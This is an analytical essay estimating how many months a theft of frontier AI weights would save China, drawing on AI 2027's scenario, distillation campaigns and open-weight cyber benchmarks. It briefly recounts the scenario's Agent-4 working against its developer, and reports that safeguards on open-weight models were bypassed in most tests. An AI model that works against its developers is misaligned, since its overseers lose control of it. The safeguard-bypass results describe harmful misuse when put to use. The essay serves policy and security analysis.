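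Aschenbrenner replies that a model able to automate AI research is all China would need. A rival needs enough chips to run the stolen model as automated researchers, not a cluster to match the one that trained it. Those researchers can then look for ways to make better use of the remaining chips. METR's results partly support this reply. Anthropic sped up without any faster growth in its training compute, so better research can raise the pace without extra chips. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Automated researchers that found such savings would be particularly useful to a country short of chips.

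The support is limited, though. Anthropic got its speed-up with a frontier developer's compute, and METR's published findings don't show that a company with far less compute would get the same. Anthropic's redactions include METR's evidence on bottlenecks, which would help answer this question.

Running the researchers may also take more compute than the reply implies. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more compute to run their models than ordinary users do, and so can achieve much more with the same model. The figure is plainly offhand, but if it is even roughly right, a thief with the same weights and far fewer chips would not get the same research staff. It would also have to divide its chips between running the researchers and their experiments.

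The rival could save some compute by training smaller models on the stolen model's outputs. Covino and Delaney call this "take and transfer" and think it would let Chinese developers get around American export controls on chips. Smaller models need less compute to run, so the rival could run more copies. But they are usually less capable than the original, and it isn't clear that a smaller copy of an automated researcher could still do original research.

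Even if the reply is right that a few chips are enough to start an intelligence explosion, the rival also has to keep pace with the leader. Suppose the rival gets the stolen model working two months after the leader first had it, then advances at half the leader's speed because it has less compute. Six months later, it has made three months' worth of the leader's progress and is five months behind. At the leader's speed, it would still be two months behind. To catch up, it would have to move faster than the leader, which seems unlikely with the same model and less compute, unless the leader slowed down for safety or China built data centres as fast as Aschenbrenner feared.

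American export controls would therefore matter more after a theft. Greenblatt argues that the controls would have to cover the chips used to run models, since stopping China from doing large training runs would achieve little if it could steal the finished model.

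## The AI 2027 estimate: from about six months behind to about two

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race of this kind, in which the leader has more chips and the rival has stolen one of its models. The scenario and Dean's supplement on security give probably the most explicit published estimate of how a theft would change the American lead over China. The team doesn't state how much time China saves, but the figure can be calculated from the gaps they give before and after the theft.

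The numbers come from a story that the team wrote as a best guess, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called it one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They were also much more confident in their forecasts up to the end of 2026 than in those for 2027, when the theft takes place.

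### What happens before and after the theft

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government has begun to merge the country's AI research into a single project led by DeepCent. China's leaders think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They must choose between stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

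In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027, and the model can triple the speed of the company's algorithmic research. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but much weaker at deciding which ones are worth running. China, which has been waiting, steals it in February. Russia also tries to steal it but fails. Its spies obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country with no major AI project of its own.

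By August, DeepCent has Agent-2 running and has trained it further. The company is now two months behind but advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent's research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

Dean lists both companies' multipliers at several dates. A second estimate of the gap is the time between OpenBrain reaching a given multiplier and DeepCent reaching the same one. The last column below is inferred from the scenario and the supplement, neither of which gives these figures.

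| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | How long before OpenBrain had DeepCent's multiplier (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 7 to 10 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | about 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | about 2 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 to 2 months |

The August row agrees with the scenario, in which OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June. The December 2026 row is less reliable because OpenBrain's multiplier rises by only 0.7 during 2026, so rounding it by 0.1 changes the estimated lag by nearly two months. Still, China seems to be closest soon after the theft and slightly further behind by August, when OpenBrain has moved on to Agent-3.

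### How many months the theft saves

The simplest estimate of the time saved is the gap before the theft minus the gap after it, or about four months. This figure is an inference, since AI 2027 never states it.

The formula for time saved gives the same answer. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January and China steals it in February, so *s* is about one month. In notes to the forum version of the scenario, AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, estimates that DeepCent needs a month or so, with Agent-2's help, to get its mixed and often inferior chips working almost as efficiently as American ones, so *a* is also about one month. If China would otherwise have matched Agent-2 after six months, the theft saves it four months.

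The formula and the subtraction agree partly by luck, because they measure different things. The formula measures how much sooner China has Agent-2, and the subtraction measures how much closer China is to OpenBrain in August, when both have moved beyond Agent-2.

#### Reasons the saving could be larger

Subtracting two months from six gives the time saved only if China would still have been six months behind in August without the theft, but the gap would probably have widened. In the scenario, China is already falling behind on algorithms in mid-2026 because its weaker models give its researchers less help.

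In December 2026, DeepCent's multiplier is three-quarters of OpenBrain's. Suppose that without Agent-2, DeepCent had spent February to August repeating OpenBrain's earlier progress at three-quarters of the speed OpenBrain had made it. In those six months, DeepCent would have advanced as far as OpenBrain had in four and a half, and the gap would have grown from six months to seven and a half. Since the gap after the theft was about two months, the theft would have saved roughly five and a half months rather than four.

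That is probably near the top of the range, because DeepCent's own models would have improved over those six months and raised its multiplier. China also learns a lot from American companies without stealing weights. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress". A country that mainly follows another tends to stay about the same distance behind it. If that describes China, the gap would not have widened much and the saving would be closer to four months.

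#### Reasons to credit the weights with less

OpenBrain insiders also help China close the gap. Dean estimates that in December 2026 about 20 of the 2,000 employees with access to OpenBrain's most sensitive information are passing it to China, either willingly or under pressure. By August 2027, only 200 employees have this access, and one of them is passing information to China. Before that last spy is gone, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

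These secrets matter, but only part of their effect should be subtracted from the time saved. Spies were already stealing secrets when China was six months behind, so the six-month gap already reflects some of that theft. A more important factor may be that a secret is worth more in 2027, when OpenBrain's research is moving several times faster and each month produces more to steal.

China's reorganisation also helps. In mid-2026 the project led by DeepCent has almost half of China's AI compute. That is about 6% of the world's total, and the share rises to 10% a year later. This would have made DeepCent faster even if it had stolen nothing.

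The theft also has drawbacks for China. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, and the government helps OpenBrain with its security. Dean expects American sabotage to lower China's research multiplier by 10% in August and 40% in December, although some of this would probably have happened anyway. The two-month gap already includes these effects, so the four-month gain is closer to a net saving than to the time the weights alone would save.

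There is no good way to divide the four-month reduction among the weights, the spies and the reorganisation, because the scenario doesn't include a case where China has the spies but not the weights. The weights probably account for most of it, since the gap shrinks so abruptly between December and April.

#### Other descriptions of the same gap

The team has not been consistent about the gap either. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the scenario against critics who thought it underrated China, puts China three to six months behind through 2028 despite its theft of weights and secrets. Compared with a lag of about six months before the theft, that is a saving of three months at most, and possibly none. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the scenario for general readers, instead describes China as stealing the weights and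 maintaining "near-parity".

The two-month figure deserves more weight than either of these because it comes with a date and fits the multipliers. But the team describes the outcome of the same imagined theft as anything from near-parity to a six-month lag, so the estimated saving of four months can't be accurate to within a month or two.

### Why two months in 2027 are longer than six months in 2026

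China would have to do more research to catch up in August, when it is two months behind, than before the theft, when it was six months behind.

OpenBrain's multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress rises from 10 to 25 between June and August. Two months of progress would equal 20 months at the pace without AI if the multiplier stayed at 10, and 50 months if it were 25 throughout. The actual figure is between these, at about 33 months if the multiplier rises at a steady percentage rate. Before the theft, the multiplier was about 2, so six months of progress equaled only about 12 months without AI.

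These figures cover only algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary progress. AI researchers don't make compute grow any faster in the scenario, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The table applies the same rule to three lags. All its figures are inferences from the scenario's multipliers.

| China's lag | Algorithmic progress it represents, at the pace without AI | Overall progress it represents, at the pace without AI |
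|---|---|---|
| Six months, just before the theft | about 12 months | about 9 months |
| Two months, in August 2027 | about 33 months | about 17 months |
| Six months, in August 2027, if the lag had not changed | about 55 months | about 30 months |

So in August, China has more algorithmic progress to make up than it did before the theft. It has 33 months' worth to make up, but without the theft it would have had about 55.

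A multiplier also compares rates of progress without showing how long they can last. The team points out that research eventually runs into diminishing returns and physical limits, and that faster researchers reach them sooner. At Dean's multiplier of 1,000 for December 2027, researchers would make about 19 years of algorithmic progress in a week, but there may not be 19 years of progress left to make. If OpenBrain reached such a limit and stopped, DeepCent could catch up soon afterwards, and OpenBrain's advantage would have lasted only as long as the calendar gap.

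Two calendar months is the better measure of how long the leader will have a weapon that its rival lacks, while 33 research months is the better measure of how much more capable the leader's models are. In the scenario, American defence officials worry that a six-month lead might leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The same lead would not have worried them in 2024, when six months of progress made much less difference.

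The lead in calendar time also determines whether the leading company can pause without falling behind. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to suspend it. The evidence is circumstantial, and because DeepCent is two months behind, a pause could give China the lead. With a lead of six months or more, OpenBrain could spend two months investigating and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner worried about a short lead for the same reason.

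### Why China succeeds only once

In the scenario, OpenBrain trains two more important models in the months after the theft, and China steals neither. The team thought a second theft was very plausible but treated the question as a toss-up and left it out.

One reason is that OpenBrain tightens security soon after the theft by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres, which does it little harm. AI Futures Project estimates that a similar theft would then take more than three months. China could mount a more intensive operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would have advance warning.

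The team's other reason was that China, only two to three months behind through 2027, would gain too little from another theft to justify the increased cost and preparation. The formula supports this if the theft takes over three months. On Dean's figures, DeepCent's multiplier would pass 25, OpenBrain's level in August, by about October without another theft, so a copy that arrived in November or December would be out of date.

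Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, thought a second theft was more likely than not. He guessed that China would have stolen the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights as well. He had become less confident in limits on the data leaving a data centre, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models that they trained for longer after the initial stage. He agreed that a single theft was plausible, and noted that the scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very good in December 2027, and that progress is so fast that there is time for only a few operations lasting a month or more.

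Greenblatt's view seems more convincing. In this scenario, the amount of progress made in a month grows over time, which weakens the argument that two or three months are not worth stealing. When OpenBrain gets Agent-4 in September, its multiplier is about 50, so each month brings more than four years of algorithmic progress. If China could obtain Agent-4 even a month sooner, its leaders would have good reason to commit large resources and accept a serious risk of discovery. Only the security argument is strong enough to rule out such a theft.

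That argument depends on the American government acting quickly. In a January 2025 workshop poll, ten participants gave, on average, a 47% chance that the government would discover a theft of frontier weights within a month, and a 42% chance that a very large American computing cluster would meet SL5 standards before 2028. Dean raised both figures for the scenario, on the grounds that AI would be advancing fast and the government would be more involved. That may be right, but the participants thought the security improvement that prevents a later theft was less likely than not to happen in time.

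A second theft would save few additional calendar months, because China is only about two months behind. If China got Agent-4 running a month after OpenBrain first had it, the lag would fall to one month, for a total saving of five of the original six months. The second theft would matter more when measured in research months, and it could also keep DeepCent working at a higher speed.

### Which numbers come from models, polls or judgement

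The share of compute is the best-supported input. In its defence of the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Because American chips are spread across competing companies, it gave the leading company 15 to 20% of the world total. It assumed that China would concentrate two-thirds of its chips in one project, DeepCent, which would then have 10%. The two-to-one ratio therefore depends on a political forecast, that China will centralise its chips, as well as on chip counts.

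The leader's multiplier comes from a model of how AI speeds up research, which includes a shortage of compute for experiments. The team calculated that even if AI multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000, and each was as good as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times faster. Dean lists a separate series of multipliers for DeepCent but does not show how he derived them. The estimate that DeepCent is two months behind depends on its multiplier of 10.

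Most of the security forecasts draw on polls. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents at an AI security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. In the January poll, participants gave even odds that a government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it selected people to avoid this. These groups are small, and people who attend AI security workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do. Dean reports no question about how much time a theft would save.

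The initial gap of six months is a judgement. AI Futures Project began with DeepSeek's R1, which came out a month after o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled. The team thought the true gap was longer because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for some months before it released o1. Estimating the gap from internal models this way is reasonable, since those are the models a thief would want, but it doesn't give a precise number. The date of the theft and the decision to include only one theft are also judgements.

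The four-month saving is the difference between two gaps that are largely the team's informed guesses rather than the output of a model. The numbers fit together fairly well, and the calculation is still useful because a critic can see which assumptions would have to change to get a different answer.

### How the scenario compares with events in 2026

The team has checked its forecasts twice in 2026. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The speed-up from AI research assistants was further behind, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

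If the rest of the scenario were delayed in proportion, the theft of a model equivalent to Agent-2 would happen between about April and November 2027 instead of in February. But real AI may be catching up with the scenario on research speed. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, which is, if anything, higher than the overall speed-up implied by OpenBrain's multiplier of 2 for December 2026.

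The team's forecasts of when the most powerful AI will arrive have shifted both later and earlier. FutureSearch, whose forecasters built their own versions of the scenario's timelines model, reports that several of the scenario's authors moved to later dates during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back to earlier ones in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively, compared with the end of 2027 in the original scenario. If progress toward superintelligence is slower, less research would be done each month, so a two-month lag would leave China less far behind than it does in the scenario.

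*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judges AI 2027's assumption of a six-month gap "basically right" and its figure of 12% for China's share of compute still reasonable. One index of capability suggested a gap of four months instead. In that case, a theft that left China two months behind would save it only two months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspect that the index understates the gap, since no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview.

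Real AI companies' security lags behind that in the scenario, where OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026. The three doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents, though they say the weights themselves may be better protected. The American companies are also closer together than the team expected. In the scenario, OpenBrain's domestic competitors are three to nine months behind, but AI Futures Project found in February that the leading companies were within about two months of each other. A spy can therefore target whichever of them has the weakest defences without settling for a much older model.

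The largest miss is the prediction of a national AI project in China. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw no sign by August 2026 that the Chinese government had merged its companies' research or made acquiring compute a top priority. The estimate depends heavily on that merger, which gives DeepCent half as much compute as OpenBrain. In AI Futures Project's earlier estimate, DeepSeek alone had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute and OpenAI had 5 to 10%. A single Chinese company that stole a model like Agent-2 could still match it about as early as DeepCent does, if the company had enough chips to run it. But with so little compute for experiments and training, six months later the company would probably be more than two months behind.

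## The claim that theft saves little because similar models are already available

AI 2027 assumes that without the theft, China would have stayed about six months behind. If China could instead download a comparable model after two or three months, stealing the weights would save it almost nothing. Banerjee raises this possibility in a short post on why someone might steal a model, as a reason to doubt that a thief could resell the weights for much, even if some governments might pay $100 million or more. The same reasoning applies to a state that wants the model for its own use.

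Banerjee wrote the post in little over an hour, and the view has more in its favour than the post includes.

### Why a free model may be good enough

A published model usually comes with a licence, instructions and software that runs it, so a rival state can adapt it faster than a stolen one. The state also avoids the diplomatic consequences of getting caught stealing, and it doesn't have to use up a route into the developer's network that it may want later.

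Banerjee lists the freedom to remove a model's safeguards as another reason to steal one, but open-weight models offer that freedom too. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Safeguards also did little to hinder the tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

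Banerjee also argues that a thief learns little from the weights about building the next model, but this argument has two qualifications. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might extract algorithmic secrets by asking the model about them, although a commenter on the post doubted that this would work. And anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too. In that case the theft may save a lot of time, but some of that saving would come from the secrets stolen alongside the weights.

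The estimate of a "couple of months" is too short for 2026. Epoch AI found that, on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. But the conclusion that theft saves little doesn't depend on the exact figure. If an equivalent open-weight model arrives after four months and a thief needs three to get a stolen copy working, the theft saves one month. The four-month average measures the past gap, so the saving would be larger if the leader is now improving faster than the developers of open-weight models.

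Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model with a research multiplier of five, which could let a lagging country overtake its rivals. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were well short of that multiplier in October 2026. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that doesn't help with research may be less valuable to steal.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival can also distill a stronger model instead of waiting for someone to publish a comparable one. This requires only user access to the stronger model, through anywhere from one account to several thousand.

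Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The developers mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in programming, reasoning and using software tools.

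Distillation can also start very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A spy would be unlikely to steal the weights that soon after a release.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation bypasses the defences American companies have built against weight theft. Even if a company secures its weights, a rival can copy some of the model's capabilities from the outputs the company sells. CNAS describes four uses for those outputs. A rival can train on the American model's answers, or on its step-by-step reasoning if the rival can trick the model into revealing it. It can also have the American model clean up other training data, or grade the attempts of the rival's model at a problem. Once one Chinese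 developer has trained a model this way, others can distill from that model instead.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that builds open models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges Anthropic detected came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers. The exchanges contained about 23 to 63 times as many. But Lambert called quantity a crude measure of impact and thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have made any real difference to its next model.

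### How much time distillation saves

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. Anthropic wrote that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take, but didn't say what fraction. The closest thing to a number comes from the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, where Mahmood (2026) wrote in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that without distillation the American lead "might be far larger than seven months".

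Mahmood's evidence is that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American models since early 2025. Chinese developers would produce this steady gap if they distilled each new American model and released their own a few months later. But they would also produce it if, for example, they copied published methods or hired people who know them, so the gap is weak evidence for distillation in particular.

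CNAS says a better estimate is hard to get because an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. No outsider has the data or the starting model, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks distillation must be useful, because otherwise competitive and technically skilled companies would be making a remarkable mistake. That is a good reason to think distillation saves them something, but it could be money rather than time. Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese developers' results in the later stages of training, or that its effect would be easy to measure as a time gap.

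In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models would not slow them down much. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, and says it distills too. Beren thinks distilled answers mostly give a model a start on a new kind of problem. The big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts, which teach it more than another model's would. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. If they had to, Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write similar material, as American developers do.

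Helen Toner takes a position between these. In the April 2026 testimony discussed earlier, she told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. She said several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists and other kinds of theft. Hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies, and much of it could probably be used to train models.

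Toner offered this partly as a warning against policies that focus only on distillation, but it also bears on Banerjee's argument. If Toner is right that distillation isn't the main thing keeping Chinese models close, American companies would widen the gap less by preventing it than they would if it were, and a rival would still have a similar model fairly soon without stealing one.

### What stolen weights add to distillation

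The more time a rival already saves through distillation, the less it saves through theft. Suppose it would need 15 months to match a model without distillation or theft, and distillation cuts that to eight. If it would have a stolen copy working at month three, theft saves five months, rather than the 12 it would save without distillation.

Stopping distillation would therefore make weights more valuable to steal. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that many people expect distillation to end soon because American companies and the government are delaying or limiting the release of the strongest models. If it does end, some of the effort now spent on fake accounts might go into espionage.

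Theft also gives a rival things that distillation can't. Toner pointed out that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some phases of training, and the rival must do the rest itself. A rival that steals the weights gets the finished model, including everything it learned from reinforcement learning, and can keep training it. The rival can also see the model's full reasoning, which American companies try to hide, and the probability it gives to each possible next word. Lambert notes that distillation in its original technical sense requires those probabilities and that companies don't reveal them to customers.

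Distillation has one advantage over stolen weights for a country short of chips. The American company's computers generate the answers used as training data, so the rival can keep its own chips for training. With stolen weights, it has to use those chips to generate the data too.

Distillation also gives uneven results. Lambert thinks it helps most where a developer has not yet built its own way of training a skill. Even then, training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skill is easier to extract, or because Chinese companies have put more effort into the skills that make money.

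The same difficulty arises with Kimi-K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, which did much worse at hacking than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this as support for the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The reasoning seems to be that a rival can't copy a skill the American model refuses to use for customers. That is plausible, but Moonshot may also have prioritized programming over hacking.

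### How long Mythos Preview went unmatched

Mythos Preview is a good test of Banerjee's premise because Anthropic kept it from general release after announcing it on 7 April. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company held it back because of what it could do for hackers. Chinese developers could not openly buy access to the model and distill it, so they could only build something similar, perhaps with help from weaker American models that were on sale.

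Mythos Preview was an especially large advance in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The model improved mainly in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. AISI's July study put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Adding the two figures suggests that open-weight models would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, if both trends continued. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

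#### Finding flaws

Open-weight models caught up fastest at finding flaws in software. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Reproducing a published analysis is probably easier than finding the flaw first, so these studies don't show that the small models were as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

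Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June, performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted bug-finding. If so, a free equivalent arrived in just over two months. One of Sivesind's sources was the security company Semgrep, whose co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at finding one type of flaw. That result isn't direct evidence about Mythos, and Dennison stressed that open-weight models had not caught up with Mythos's most consequential abilities.

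It is also possible to find more flaws without a better model. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests.

#### Attacking networks and building exploits

CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks but still well below the strongest closed American models. Some commentators took GLM-5.2 as proof that restricting Mythos was pointless, as Uren (2026) argued in late June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but this conclusion was premature for harder tasks.

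The difference shows in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3, released in July, reached step 17 and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. By then the best American models were reaching step 28.5.

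Kimi-K3 did worse at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of the gap with Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. If they are right, a free equivalent took a little under five months to appear.

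Other measures are less favourable to GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored above newer American models on one bug-finding test but did less well on other security and programming tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined cyber index and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. This lag is compatible with the more favourable results if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often or on easier targets.

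Z.ai approached Mythos Preview within months, even though the model's developer had kept it off the general market. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, the later stages of training. This fits Beren's view that reinforcement learning matters more than distillation, but it doesn't rule out distillation from other American models, since developers also use much of their distilled data in post-training.

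#### What a theft of Mythos Preview would have saved

The table gives estimates of how much time a thief would have saved if it had Mythos Preview running three months after the announcement. They are inferences from the dates above and, in the last row, also from scaling01's forecast for Chinese models, which might not be open-weight.

| Ability | When a rival model matched Mythos Preview | Time saved by theft |
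|---|---|---|
| Targeted bug-finding | About 2 months, on Sivesind's account | None |
| Building complete exploits | Just under 5 months, on the judgement of Fasano and colleagues | Just under 2 months |
| Cyber skills overall | Not by late August, on Barry's index | More than about 2 months |
| General capability | 8.6 to 11 months (forecast) | 5.6 to 8 months |

If the count starts on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access to the model, a thief who had it working three months later would have gained more than three months on exploits and about half a month on finding bugs.

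So Banerjee's argument works well for some abilities, but it is weakest for those at which a new model is unusually good, which are also the ones a thief is most likely to want.

Gaining two or three months could also be more useful to a thief than it sounds. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state that had stolen the model during those months could have searched for the same flaws and exploited them before anyone fixed them. Banerjee's exception for models that speed up research should therefore probably also cover models that are much better at breaking into networks than any available model.

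## How the estimates have changed since 2023 with the gap between American and Chinese models

Stealing a model can save China at most the time it would have needed to match that model on its own, and that time has fallen since 2023. By one measure, China took 14 months to match GPT-4, and by another, it took eight months to match GPT-5. Estimates of the time a theft would save have also fallen, from Nevo's "years" in 2024 to the four months that AI 2027 implied in 2025. But these estimates come from different people and cover different thefts, and the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models explains only part of the drop.

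### The gap from 2023 to 2026

DW, the German broadcaster, says China has gone from up to five years behind the United States to just a few months behind. The measurements going back to 2023 show a large American lead, but not one of five years. Fortune (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives scores from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. In May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the American lead was 39 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 85% of the time with a 300-point lead and about 56% of the time with a 39-point lead.

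Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap measured in months. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the best American model was no better than that one, counting scores within one point on its capability index as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

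The Council on Foreign Relations, in its analysis of DeepSeek's V4, and Mahmood both mention a seven-month American lead, which probably comes from this average. The average covers three years, so the gap on a particular date can be larger or smaller. Under Epoch's method, the gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. In December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. In July 2026 scaling01 used the same index to estimate a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but this was the day after Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, when the gap had just dropped.

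Other estimates from 2025 were both higher and lower than seven months. After DeepSeek released R1 that January, Covino and Delaney cited experts who thought China was 7 to 10 months behind. In May, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated a lag of three to six months, using experts' assessments and public ratings of the kind Arena publishes, and judged that the lag was shortening. Different people made these two estimates in different ways, so the difference between them doesn't mean that China gained four months.

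Two government institutes published measurements of the gap in 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's result is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because one organisation tested both years' models. But it covers only cyber ability, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about anything else.

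AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on other organisations' data for this point, also found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models instead rose slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four months in a later one. The two averages cover different periods, with the later one starting in January 2026.

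#### How long China took to match particular models

These backward-looking gaps also give past values of *g*, the month in which China would match the stolen model unaided. If DeepSeek V4 Pro reached GPT-5's level eight months after GPT-5 came out, then *g* was eight for a theft of GPT-5 at its release. The table applies this to four American models. The last column is inferred, assuming as before that a thief has the model running three months after its release or announcement.

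| American model | When a Chinese model matched it | Months after release or announcement | Time a theft would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | May 2024 (Epoch AI) | 14 | 11 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Not by December 2025 (Epoch AI) | More than about 8 | More than about 5 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 | About 5 months |
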